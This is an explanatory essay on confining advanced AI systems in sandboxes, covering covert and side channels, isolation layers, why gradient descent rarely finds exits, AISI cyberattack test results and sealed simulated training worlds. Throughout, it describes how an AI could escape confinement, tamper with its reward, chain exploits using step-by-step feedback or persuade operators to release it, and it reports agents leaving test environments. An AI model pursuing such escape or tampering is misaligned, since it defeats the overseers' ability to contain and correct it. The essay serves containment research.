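# Sandboxing advanced AI systems: when confinement works, why it fails against a system that looks for a way out, and whether encryption could make it hold

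## What confinement means and what it is meant to prevent

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program inside it can affect or learn outside it. Browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes, and cloud companies use them to keep one customer's programs away from another's. Sandboxes matter for artificial intelligence because language models now work as agents: the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the institute runs these commands in a sandbox to keep them away from sensitive systems and data.

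The goal of a sandbox is confinement, which means that nothing crosses its boundary except through channels the builder has permitted. If the program inside affects anything outside without permission, it has escaped.

### Lampson's problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the problem its name. It describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on data he wants to keep private. The service could be a tax calculator, for example. If it does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong answers and can demand his money back, but if it passes his data to the program's owner, he will generally see no sign of it. Ordinary access control can't prevent this leak, because the service has to read the data to do its work.

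Some of the leaks that Lampson listed are crude, such as the service writing the customer's data into a file in its owner's directory or sending him a message. Others are less obvious. The owner must get a copy of the bill, so the service can encode a few bits of the data in the amount. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, which slows the rest of the machine in a pattern that another program can time and decode. This route is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero. He called such routes covert channels because nobody designed them to carry information.

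Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program may call on no other program, but he dismissed this as "quite impractical". He defended a version in which the customer specifies in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The customer computes the bill himself, and the service can only accept or refuse it, as with a purchase order. The operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk accesses until its behaviour matches what the customer specified. Because this may be inefficient, Lampson also suggested tolerating some leakage and capping its rate. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels seems to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to a summary of his paper in Purdue University lecture slides. He thought a system could close the other channels with little overhead.

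### Side channels, outward and inward

A permitted channel is a route that the builder of the sandbox intends, such as a typed answer or the bill. A side channel is a route that the builder did not intend. (The bill shows that a permitted channel can also carry more than anyone meant it to.)

An output side channel lets the confined program affect the outside world or send signals to it. Bruce Schneier's *Side Channels Are Common* reports, for example, that a PC's own microphone picks up electromagnetic leakage from the machine's computations, and that the traces survive in the audio of an ordinary internet call.

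An input side channel instead brings the program information about the outside. Suppose a computer splits a long list of numbers evenly among eight processor cores to add them up. Because the computer rounds as it adds, the last digits of the total depend on how it split the list, and a program that examines those digits learns something about the hardware. The example comes from a commenter on *Side-channels*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher davidad. In the post, davidad argues that careful engineering can close the inward routes but can never entirely close the outward ones, because an eavesdropper outside the computer can use any physical instrument, while a program inside has only its inputs.

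Lampson was concerned only with information getting out. A tax calculator has no use for facts about the machine it runs on. With an AI, the information that gets in matters too, because knowledge of its surroundings could help it escape. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat hardware and software manuals as sensitive, along with personal details of the researchers and books on psychology or negotiation. They were reassured that researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. This is less reassuring now that developers train large models on scrapes of the web that contain all of these things.

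### What each layer still shares

The usual layers of isolation differ mainly in what they leave in common between the program and everything else.

- Process isolation runs the program directly on the host's operating system but restricts its view. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of Linux namespaces, which provide a process with its own process list, network and file mounts. The program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request for a file, memory or the network.
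- A container packages a program with the files it needs and presents it with what looks like an operating system of its own. The host's kernel still does the work underneath, as Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, explain, so a bug in that kernel is, in the words of *Tracekit Box* (2026), a bug in all the containers on the machine.
- A virtual machine has its own kernel. It shares the physical processor and memory with its neighbours, along with the hypervisor, the software that divides these among them. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, notes that many cloud providers run untrusted code in a stripped-down kind called a microVM.
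- An air gap is the absence of any network connection. The computer still shares a building and a power supply with the outside, and people still carry results out of the room.

Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not stop a program from falsifying its own test results, interfering with the monitoring or altering the hardware it runs on. They also searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years, so they did not trust any single software layer. They advised stacking layers of different kinds, so that one flaw does not open the whole system.

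A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects its host well but barely confines its program, so AISI rates a sandbox separately on the tools it offers the model, its protection of the host and its control of network traffic. These aims can conflict. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, lets researchers lock a sandbox down with one word, "strict", and then restore access to internet addresses, a graphics processor or web search as the task requires. Each exception may be reasonable, but it also gives the program more access beyond the sandbox.

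### How an AI differs from other software

Ordinary software gets past a boundary because someone wrote it to, or because someone exploited a bug. A searching system, meaning a model that considers possible actions, tries some and uses the results to choose the next, may also reason about its own boundary and, even without malice, treat it as an obstacle to finishing its task. Prasakis designs for an agent that is an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of whether the cause is an instruction planted in a web page or a mistake by the model. To show how hard confinement has become, he cites the OpenAI agents that left their test environment in 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

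A small leak can also do more harm when a program is capable enough to choose what it leaks. If a tax calculator can smuggle out one bit, there is no reason to expect it to be the most damaging one, but Schroeder de Witt (2026) observes in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a strategic program can choose that bit. When the harm depends on one yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis, a single bit is enough. Lampson's fallback of capping the leak rate, the easiest of his remedies, then protects very little. This conceptual argument seems right as long as the recipient shares enough background with the sender to know what the bit refers to, but it loses its force when the harm is spread over many bits of a record.

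The other difference is what people want from the confined system. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) recounts the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 point that an AI completely imprisoned in a virtual world cannot help with any real-world problem, because it has no access to facts about the real world. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) likewise argues that a sandbox that allows no interaction would be useless except as an experiment to see whether the AI can break out. He considers sealing the sandbox while the AI runs and reading its work only after switching it off, but the work could still be designed to trick its readers into switching the AI back on outside the sandbox.

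### The case for confinement

The modest claim for sandboxing, that it limits the damage from accidents, is hard to dispute. Coding agents can delete valuable files on a user's machine, or install malware after making up the name of a software package. AISI says accidental damage to infrastructure is currently its main concern when it tests agents. A sandbox limits the damage to whatever the user chose to put inside it. Many people still run agents without one. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding agent users in Prasakis's survey used a sandbox, though he recruited through his own contacts and treats the figure as anecdotal.

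Confinement also gives developers a place to find out what a model does before they release it. AISI runs some tests to see whether agents can get out of a sandbox, and nobody should run those on a machine that matters. Babcock and colleagues base their case for containment on this need for testing. They concede that it is no long-term solution, but want to use it to build AIs that would not need containing. They argue that developers are very unlikely to get such a system right on the first try, and containment gives them time to try again. With alarms between the layers of containment, a program that breaks through one layer sets one off while its developers can still shut it down.

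Unlike training a model to behave well, confinement can also give protection whose strength does not depend on the model. *Containment Verification* (2026) develops this idea for a layer of ordinary code that sits between the model and the world and passes on only the actions on a fixed list. If the builders prove that the code meets its specification, a more capable model still gets no new entries on the list. Confinement can still fail if the running system differs from the specification, or if the specification left something out. The guarantee also weakens as the list gets broader. If one permitted action is "run any command", the proof gives no more protection than the restrictions on those commands.

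### The case against

Useful agents can usually run commands. The core of the objection is that the channels that make a system useful also weaken its sandbox. Even with a text-only interface, Conitzer notes, a system can persuade a person to change something on its behalf.

If a sufficiently dangerous AI escapes even once, there might be no second chance to contain it, whereas a bank that loses data can tighten its controls and carry on. The risk of at least one escape also grows with the number of boxes. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) concedes this drawback of its own proposal to keep many systems in separate boxes. For example, if each of 100 boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one failed that year would be about 63%.

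A boundary can also make people careless. A team that trusts its sandbox may run a model it would not otherwise have run, or give the model one more tool. Schroeder de Witt claims that the classical guarantees no longer imply the safe outcomes designers tend to read into them, not that the guarantees are false.

Some writers go further and hold that confinement cannot work at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also by Yampolskiy, cites a general consensus among researchers that nobody can maintain it, and quotes Chalmers's verdict that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". It also draws on a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. That proof does not rule out showing that a particular program is harmless, just as programmers can prove that particular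 programs finish even though no procedure can decide this for every program.

Much of the disagreement about confinement arises because each side has a different AI system in mind. A coding agent that deletes the wrong directory and a superintelligence that studies its guards need different kinds of confinement, and some kinds impose far greater burdens than others. Even for today's agents, Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that containers and microVMs are a poor fit because of the extra privileges, set-up work and start-up time they require. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) lists lost efficiency among the open problems of sandboxing. Babcock and colleagues classify virtual machines and firewalls as "light" containment. Their "heavy" containment, which they thought might hold a superintelligence, includes limiting the output to a few yes-or-no answers, putting the data centre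 somewhere very inaccessible, and running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. They expected developers in a race to refuse all of these measures because using them would make the developers fall behind. They thought responsible developers might accept a measure that kept costs within the same order of magnitude, or less than roughly ten times the cost of doing the work unconfined.

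## A training run by gradient descent: why a weak optimiser rarely finds a way out

Much of the training that developers do today does not need heavy containment. Language models get most of their abilities from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters to lower its error on a sample of data. Escaping a sandbox would not lower that error, and nothing else guides the procedure.

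### What the gradient leaves out

A model's parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers choose a loss, which is a formula for how wrong the output is. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next in the training text. Each step of SGD follows the rule

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

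Here θ stands for all the parameters, L is the loss on a small random batch of data, and η is a small number that sets the step size. For each parameter, the gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. SGD moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes a new batch and repeats.

Suppose a model with a single parameter, w, predicts y by multiplying x by w. If w is 1 and the data contain x = 2 with y = 6, the model predicts 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. The formula does not include the time the step took, the power it drew, the chip's temperature, the network connection or the bugs in the operating system, so none of these affect the gradient. If some value of w opened a hole in the sandbox, gradient descent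 would neither favour nor avoid that value unless the hole also changed the error.

SGD can exploit flaws in the data, however, because the data are part of the loss. If a mistake in preparing the data leaks the answers into the inputs, SGD will produce a model that uses the leaked answers.

During this kind of training, the model's output also goes nowhere, because the computer compares the predicted probabilities with the real text and then discards them. In a comment on tgb's forum post *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?* (2021), jimrandomh argued that a box hardly means anything for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because its training involved no input or output complicated enough to raise a security concern and the model was not clever enough to do much with its surroundings. The second reason is less convincing now, but the first still holds for any model while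 it is only learning to predict a fixed text.

### Reinforcement learning strengthens what it samples

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The leading methods still rely on SGD, as Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) note in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They need a different formula for the gradient, because nobody can write down the derivative of a video game or a web server.

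Suppose the model goes through an episode, takes action a₁ in situation s₁, then a₂ in s₂, and so on, and ends with a total reward R. Training should raise the average reward, J(θ). The gradient of J, known as the policy gradient, is

∇J(θ) = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, and E is the average over episodes that the model itself generates. To derive this, write J as a sum over all possible episodes of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, which turns the sum back into an average over sampled episodes. An episode's probability also depends on how the environment responds, but the parameters do not affect those responses directly, so they drop out of the gradient.

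The developer's software runs a batch of episodes and makes the actions in each one more likely in proportion to the reward. Episodes that the model never generates have no effect, so if no sampled episode contains a way out of the sandbox, the parameters do not move towards one. If every episode scores zero, the parameters do not change.

However, R is a measurement, whereas the loss in the earlier example was a formula. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the measured reward, and the update is the same whether the score came from playing the game well or from corrupting the scoreboard. An essay on the blog Cold Takes illustrates this with a hypothetical model called Alex, whose reward comes from a series of operations on its developer's servers, any of which may have security holes. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward a model for tampering with the computers that produce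 its score, which SGD on a fixed text cannot do.

### Ten steps to an exit

Whether a model ever samples a route out of the sandbox depends mostly on how long the route is and whether the model gets a signal that it is getting closer.

Suppose an exit needs 10 correct steps in a row, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each one right. If it gets no sign of progress until the end, its chance of getting all 10 right is (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so it needs about 10²⁰ attempts on average. At a million attempts a second, that would take about three million years. If the model instead learns after each step whether it worked, it can keep the steps that worked and try only the next one. Each step then takes 100 attempts on average, and all 10 take about 1,000.

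Lecture slides from MIT use a similar example to introduce timing side channels. A program checks a 128-digit password one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. There are 10¹²⁸ possible passwords, but an attacker who can tell from the timing how far the check got needs at most ten guesses per digit, or 1,280 in all.

The huge number of attempts needed in the blind case falls sharply if the assumptions change. An exit of only two steps takes about 10,000 blind attempts, which a large reinforcement learning run could easily include. A language model has also read a great deal about computers, so its actions are not uniformly random. If that reading raised its chance of getting each step right from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, it would need only about 1,000 attempts (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to find a ten-step exit with no feedback at all. Partial rewards reduce the number too, because if each correct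 step happens to raise the score a little, the policy gradient makes that step more likely before the model has found the rest.

The small number also holds only if failed attempts have no consequences. About 990 of the 1,000 attempts fail. If each failure had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the run, the system would complete all ten steps only about once in a thousand runs. This is a good argument for the alarms that Babcock and colleagues wanted between layers of containment, at least against a system that has to learn its route by trial and error.

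### When the score comes from real hardware

If this account is right, a blind procedure should rarely find unusual properties of the machine it runs on. Two well-known experiments with evolved circuits appear to be counterexamples.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip that software can rewire. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, with no clock and no outside components. This is hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. He had a genetic algorithm design the circuit. It started from 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip for five seconds, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. The experiment took two to three weeks.

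The final circuit did the task without visible error. Thompson fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit used only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when he heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

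*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a ten-transistor circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, which normally provide the timing. Evolution produced one in 10 of 20 runs. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough to pass as oscillation during each two-millisecond measurement. One group of successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them stayed connected, because they used it as a path to ground.

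The radio and the soldering iron are clear examples of input side channels. A process with no foresight found them because both experimenters scored circuits by what the physical hardware did and gave partial credit. Thompson's 1,800 bits of configuration allow about 10⁵⁴² circuits, and his algorithm tested roughly 250,000, so it succeeded only because slightly better circuits got slightly better scores. His earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Layzell likewise had to reward a strong output signal even when it was just noise, because random transistor circuits almost never oscillate. That reward gave evolution something to build on, but it also meant a radio could score well.

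In terms of the ten-step example, selection got feedback at every step. The physical effects it used were already within the circuits' reach, and using them improved the score immediately. None of the circuits affected the PCs whose signals they picked up. The experiments show that blind selection will use whatever physical influences are available and useful, but they give no reason to expect it to assemble a long escape in which only the last step improves the score.

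Bird and Layzell argue that nobody could get such a result in a simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance how the environment can affect the circuit. When the experimenters simulated the oscillators, including the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, they did not oscillate. Digital computing gives some of the same protection. In his post on side channels, davidad points out that if a computer computes a deterministic function correctly, the answer cannot depend on the hardware. This is part of why people worry less about a system like AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself with no data from the real world.

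Ordinary digital training is not quite that clean, as OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows. A neural network usually alternates linear layers, which only multiply and add, with nonlinear functions. Without those functions, a stack of layers is mathematically equivalent to a single layer, and there is much it cannot learn. But computers round extremely small numbers, below about 10⁻³⁸, to zero, and that rounding is nonlinear. OpenAI built a purely linear network, kept its internal values tiny, and trained it in two ways to recognise handwritten digits.

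The network got 92% of the test digits right when trained with the usual gradient. The software that calculates gradients uses the ideal formula, which has no rounding. OpenAI then used evolution strategies, which make random changes to the parameters and move them in the directions that actually scored better. The same network got 96.7%, because it had learned to use the rounding errors.

This is the best available evidence for the explanation above, because OpenAI kept the network and the task the same and changed mainly how it estimated the direction of improvement. But the experiment was small, and the researchers arranged the numbers so that the quirk was within reach, so it is little guide to how often such quirks matter by accident. Evolution strategies matter beyond this experiment, because OpenAI had earlier shown, to general surprise, that they could rival SGD-based reinforcement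 learning on large networks. Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper partly because of that result.

### When training produces a searching system

The model being trained could also look for a way out, even if the optimiser rarely finds one. One commenter in the 2021 discussion thought the worry was misplaced because the training program is just a simple script for finding a minimum. He was right about the script, but it produces a second program, the model, and nothing about SGD prevents that model from being a system that searches. If a task rewards considering several actions and learning from the results, a model that does so will have a lower loss or a higher reward, and training will favour it.

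tgb asked why this should matter for a model that stays in its box during training. Attempts to break out would fail and lower its score, so training should select against them. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, answered that training judges only what a model does during training, so it cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only inside the box. Charlie Steiner added that the most valuable models will be those that build up a picture of the world, and that such a model might form plans that depend on whether it is in a box. He compared this to humans, who evolved intelligence because it helped them reproduce and then used it to invent condoms.

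These arguments date from 2021, have no experiments behind them, and leave open how likely such a model is. But tgb's reply works only if attempts to break out fail. When one succeeds and raises the measured reward, the policy gradient strengthens it like any other successful behaviour.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy imagine an AI about as capable as one of the smartest humans, trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. It begins by running and jumping. Then it notices effects that humans would call bugs, but which for the AI are as much a part of the world as electricity is for us. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game, which allows a score of 2,147,483,647, the largest that fits in the game's memory. If the program that reports scores to the AI can handle larger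 numbers, the AI has a reason to get into that program too. It would then be running code on a server, where it might discover the internet and, through it, many other games of Mario with low scores.

This AI never needs to dislike its developers or want freedom. Each time it breaks through a boundary, its score rises by many orders of magnitude, which gives it the step-by-step feedback that reduces 10²⁰ attempts to 1,000. The weak point of the story is the move from the game to the server, which requires a second, unrelated flaw. An AI that found actions only by random sampling would probably never find that flaw, so the paper assumes an AI clever enough to look for one. It concludes that a container has to block even communication by radio interference and stop an AI from storing information that survives from one test to the next.

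### A 32-step test

When they wrote this in 2016, no AI could carry out a long attack on a computer system by itself. One of AISI's current tests of this ability, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the test. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

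A month later, a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

Blind sampling could not produce these results. At a 1 in 100 chance per step, a 32-step sequence would take about 10⁶⁴ attempts. To finish 60% of the time, a model needs to get past each step about 98.4% of the time, counting retries and assuming the steps are independent and equally hard. The effect of letting models process more text also looks like search, since a system that learns from its failures should improve with more attempts. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which language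 models read and write. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in AISI's results, older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest keep completing more steps as they use more tokens.

Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%, so the improvement from three to six could partly be luck. The task was also much easier than a real escape. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and left the network without active defenders. It also did not penalise the model for setting off security alerts, a difference that was enough to change the odds a great deal in the ten-step example. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also warns against confusing the ability to find a weakness in software with the ability to exploit it. Getting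 out of a well-maintained sandbox could require finding a flaw that nobody knows about, and success in a deliberately vulnerable network is only indirect evidence that a model could do so.

The results show that developers can no longer assume an escape route is safe to leave open just because it is long. They don't show that a model would try to leave without instructions.

For a training run, this matters most when the model has tools during reinforcement learning. A model that runs commands sees the result of each one, so within a single episode it can find a way out that takes many steps. If that episode earns a high reward, the policy gradient makes all of its actions more likely, including the ones that led outside. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in one of its training runs had queried an outside chatbot, so the concern applies to models still in training as well as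 finished ones.

The model also changes while the sandbox stays the same. AISI notes that a large jump in ability can come without a new release, from a later version of the same model. A sandbox that is strong enough in the first week of training may be too weak by the last, so developers need to keep testing it during the run.

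## A sealed training world: deterministic sandboxes and simulated environments

A model that can work through a 32-step attack has learned a great deal about networks and operating systems, mostly from text. If it had never learned what a computer is, it would have far less knowledge to use in looking for a way out. Some researchers therefore want to control what a system can learn as well as what it can access.

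### Two conditions

In *Side-channels*, davidad sets two conditions for this. First, developers should train only on inputs that would be just as likely in an alternate universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds with a different chemistry had built the AI. Second, the computation must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same result. The program gets no clock, network connection or outside randomness, and it runs on error-correcting memory. Developers can still shuffle their data if they use a fixed list of numbers that only looks random. If both conditions hold, he argues, even a superintelligent AI built for one task could not learn any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

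To see why, call the inputs X, and let W be some fact about the outside world, such as the genome of a virus. In a deterministic sandbox, everything the program ever computes, Y, is a function of its inputs, so Y = f(X). Processing data cannot add information about W that the data did not contain, which means that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I(W; Y) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about W. If X would have been equally likely whatever W was, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left. A cleverer program is just a different f, so cleverness does not help. The program can still prove theorems, which hold in every universe. It might also work out that whatever is running it has a certain amount of computing power, though davidad isn't sure of even that.

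His main example is self-play in Go, as with AlphaZero, because the program receives no information about people or chemistry. He also suggests training a system on a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with randomly shaped objects, which would give it more uses in engineering but carry somewhat more risk.

Even Go leaks a little information, because people chose the game and wrote the program. The 19 by 19 board is an accident of history that octopus minds might not share. Splitting a sum among eight cores also leaves traces in the result, even when the computation is perfectly deterministic. A commenter on the post counted more clues in the format computers use for fractions, such as a few bits from the exponent size and a few more from the rounding. Davidad replied that many of these choices are natural. He expected at least 10% of alien computers to share one of them, a special treatment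 of extremely small numbers. On that estimate, a program that detects this treatment would gain at most about 3.3 bits of information. These clues are all about computers, though, not subjects like virology, and nobody in the discussion knew how many bits an AI would need before they became useful.

A language model trained on the internet violates the first condition completely, because web text describes this universe, including its people, viruses and sandboxes. Making the training deterministic would not help, because the model would learn the same virology from the same pages on every run. Davidad names Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, among the datasets that fail. His guarantee covers game-playing systems and perhaps some engineering tools, but not the models that most people now worry about.

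### Running a model without a clock

Davidad warns that an ordinary container or virtual machine will not meet the second condition. He cites smart contracts as a precedent for meeting it. These are programs that every computer in a blockchain network runs for itself. The computers have to agree on the result, so the software must behave identically on all of them. He says developers found it straightforward to modify WebAssembly, a format for running code in browsers and elsewhere, to behave this way.

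Training a large model is harder to make deterministic, because thousands of processors work at once and their results can arrive in a different order each time. Some fast training methods let each processor update the shared model without waiting for the others. A deterministic run has to make some of them wait. Davidad concedes this, but says that large training runs had already given up these methods for other reasons, so he expects no noticeable slowdown. If he is right, the overhead (the cost of the protected computation divided by the cost of the same computation unprotected) would be close to 1. Babcock and colleagues thought responsible developers might accept an overhead of almost 10. But davidad gave no measurements, and developers would want some before changing how they train.

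A commenter called v redex pointed out that modern processors also leak information inward, to the programs they run. Spectre, for example, is a family of processor flaws that can let code in a web page read memory it has no right to see. Davidad answered that such attacks need a clock, or some other source of unpredictable timing, and that a deterministic sandbox removes those. A further reply noted that a program might find some hardware irregularity that serves as a crude timer, which would make the whole family of attacks possible again. The reply sketched one way this might happen but didn't claim that it would work.

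### Do hardware errors teach anything?

Real computers also make errors, such as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. If E stands for all the errors in a run, the program computes f(X, E), and the argument above holds only if the errors are uninformative too.

Memory faults are rare. Davidad cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and he puts the training of GPT-3 at 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying these gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults for the entire run. This may be too low for current training runs, because studies of this kind often count single memory chips while a training processor uses many, and runs have grown a lot since GPT-3. But even a hundred times as many faults would be at most six, and error correction should catch some of those.

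*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a follow-up post from December 2022, argues that the errors would be harmless anyway. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem from learning theory, which implies that no method can learn anything from data in which every pattern is equally likely. The post claims that once the developer has removed the clock, the network and the randomness, only random errors remain, and nobody can learn from those. It therefore concludes that an AI has zero probability of learning virology from data that contains none.

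The theorem doesn't quite fit, because the errors only have to be unrelated to whatever the developer wants to keep secret, not patternless. The flips of a biased coin have a pattern, for example, but nobody could learn about viruses from them. Errors can also look random and still carry information. Cosmic rays are stronger at high altitude, so a program that could count enough flipped bits could estimate how far above sea level its data centre is, though 0.06 errors would be too few.

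Errors that depend on what the computer is doing are a more serious problem for the argument. Commenters on davidad's post mention errors caused by heat, processor bugs and the way memory chips hold their charge, all of which can vary with the workload. A program that controls its own workload can switch between kinds of work and compare how often errors appear. It could also produce errors at well above the background rate, so the figure of 0.06 would no longer be a limit. The program would learn about the machine, which would help it look for a flaw.

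So zero is too low for facts about the hardware but seems about right for virology, unless the first leak leads to a second. One commenter worried that it could, since a single exploitable bug could open an inward route that nobody had planned for. These are forum arguments, and none of the participants reported trying it on a real machine.

The worry applies more to programs that have more control over their workload. A typical neural network in training goes through almost the same sequence of multiplications whatever numbers it contains, so it has little control over its workload, and SGD doesn't reward it for looking for a way out. An agent that writes and runs its own code can choose its workload freely.

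### A system can affect what it knows nothing about

Keeping outside information from a system does not stop the system from leaking information. The electromagnetic leakage that Schneier reports reaches a PC's microphone even if the program that causes it has no information about microphones. Distance is the best defence against this kind of leak, according to davidad, but it is imperfect because anyone who receives the output also learns when it arrived. Developers need other means to stop outward leaks, such as the encryption in alignment researcher Paul Christiano's cryptographic box.

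A program that knows nothing about the people outside its sandbox does not know whom to signal or what to tell them. Its permitted output still reaches people, and davidad accepts that the effects on them could be hard to avoid or even notice. For example, a system that had learned only Newtonian physics, and so nothing about people, might design an efficient machine that crushes its operator.

Developers can also let information in when they use the system's results to decide what to train next, because their decision carries information about the developers themselves. Someone who trains 1,000 versions of a model and keeps one for further development can pass up to about 10 bits into the next round (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and a hundred such rounds could let in about 1,000 bits. Davidad's first condition therefore has to cover every choice people make after seeing what the system does, and a lab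 trying to build something useful makes many such choices.

### Cannell's simulated worlds

A program that knows only Go can do little else. Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience in his free time, wants to raise much more general systems in simulated worlds that he calls simboxes. Steven Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022) describes these as virtual worlds, cut off from any network, where developers could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The AI would not know that it lived in a simulation. In Cannell's plan, it would not even have the concepts of computation and simulation, so it would be very unlikely to plan an escape.

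The first simboxes would not need to be much more complicated than the video game Minecraft. Later ones could be historical or fantasy worlds with their own books, history and system of magic. Developers would watch how the agents inside behave, measure how capable and altruistic they are, change the agents' design and try again. They would train a design in the real world only after it had done well in the simbox.

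Cannell's seal is deliberately much looser than davidad's. He wants to filter out modern knowledge and anything else that does not fit the simulated world, but he points out that a simulation is impossible without some information transfer. A world with human-like characters and books would teach its inhabitants a lot about psychology. It would also run on software with bugs, which an attentive inhabitant might find, as the imagined Super Mario player did.

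Cannell thinks the precaution would add little to the cost of development. If developers need N training runs to perfect a design, they can do all N in simboxes and then add one run outside, for N + 1 in total. With N = 20, that is 5% more runs. He estimated that the additional run would cost under $10 million. A model the size of a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 30 years of experience, or about 10⁹ seconds, would take 10²⁵ operations. A single graphics processor would need some 300 years to perform them. The estimate assumes that each processor sustains about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is optimistic, but even a much higher price per run would not change the ratio of N + 1 to N.

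A critic replied that the main difficulty is getting the data. Developers can train today's models quickly because human civilisation has already written the training set. A sealed world has to produce its own, which the critic thought would be more like simulating a civilisation than a single agent. Cannell answered that an AGI should need only about 20 years of experience, which developers could compress a hundredfold, to about ten weeks, by running many copies in parallel. As evidence he cited VPT, an OpenAI model that reached expert level in Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of play. But VPT is an awkward example, because it learned largely from online videos of people playing, and a simbox has no such videos.

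The figure of N + 1 also depends on an assumption about how AI develops. Cannell told his critic to forget about language models and think of DeepMind's work, in which agents learn in games of increasing complexity. A developer on that path already trains in simulated worlds and gives up little by keeping them sealed. Since then, the most capable systems have been trained on human text. Their developers would have to discard the data that made the models capable in order to move into a simbox, and the additional cost would be far more than that of one run.

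### What the test would show

Byrnes calls simbox testing excellent and wants people to start building the infrastructure now. But he is much less optimistic than Cannell that a simbox can both prevent escape and let developers learn what they need to know. An agent that has never heard of computation is easier to contain, but that ignorance also makes it a poor guide to how an agent that knows about computation would behave. The same training procedure might produce a well-behaved AI in a fantasy kingdom and a dangerous one in a world with data centres. Byrnes thinks the moment when an agent first understands what computation is would be especially dangerous, and risky to study even inside a simbox.

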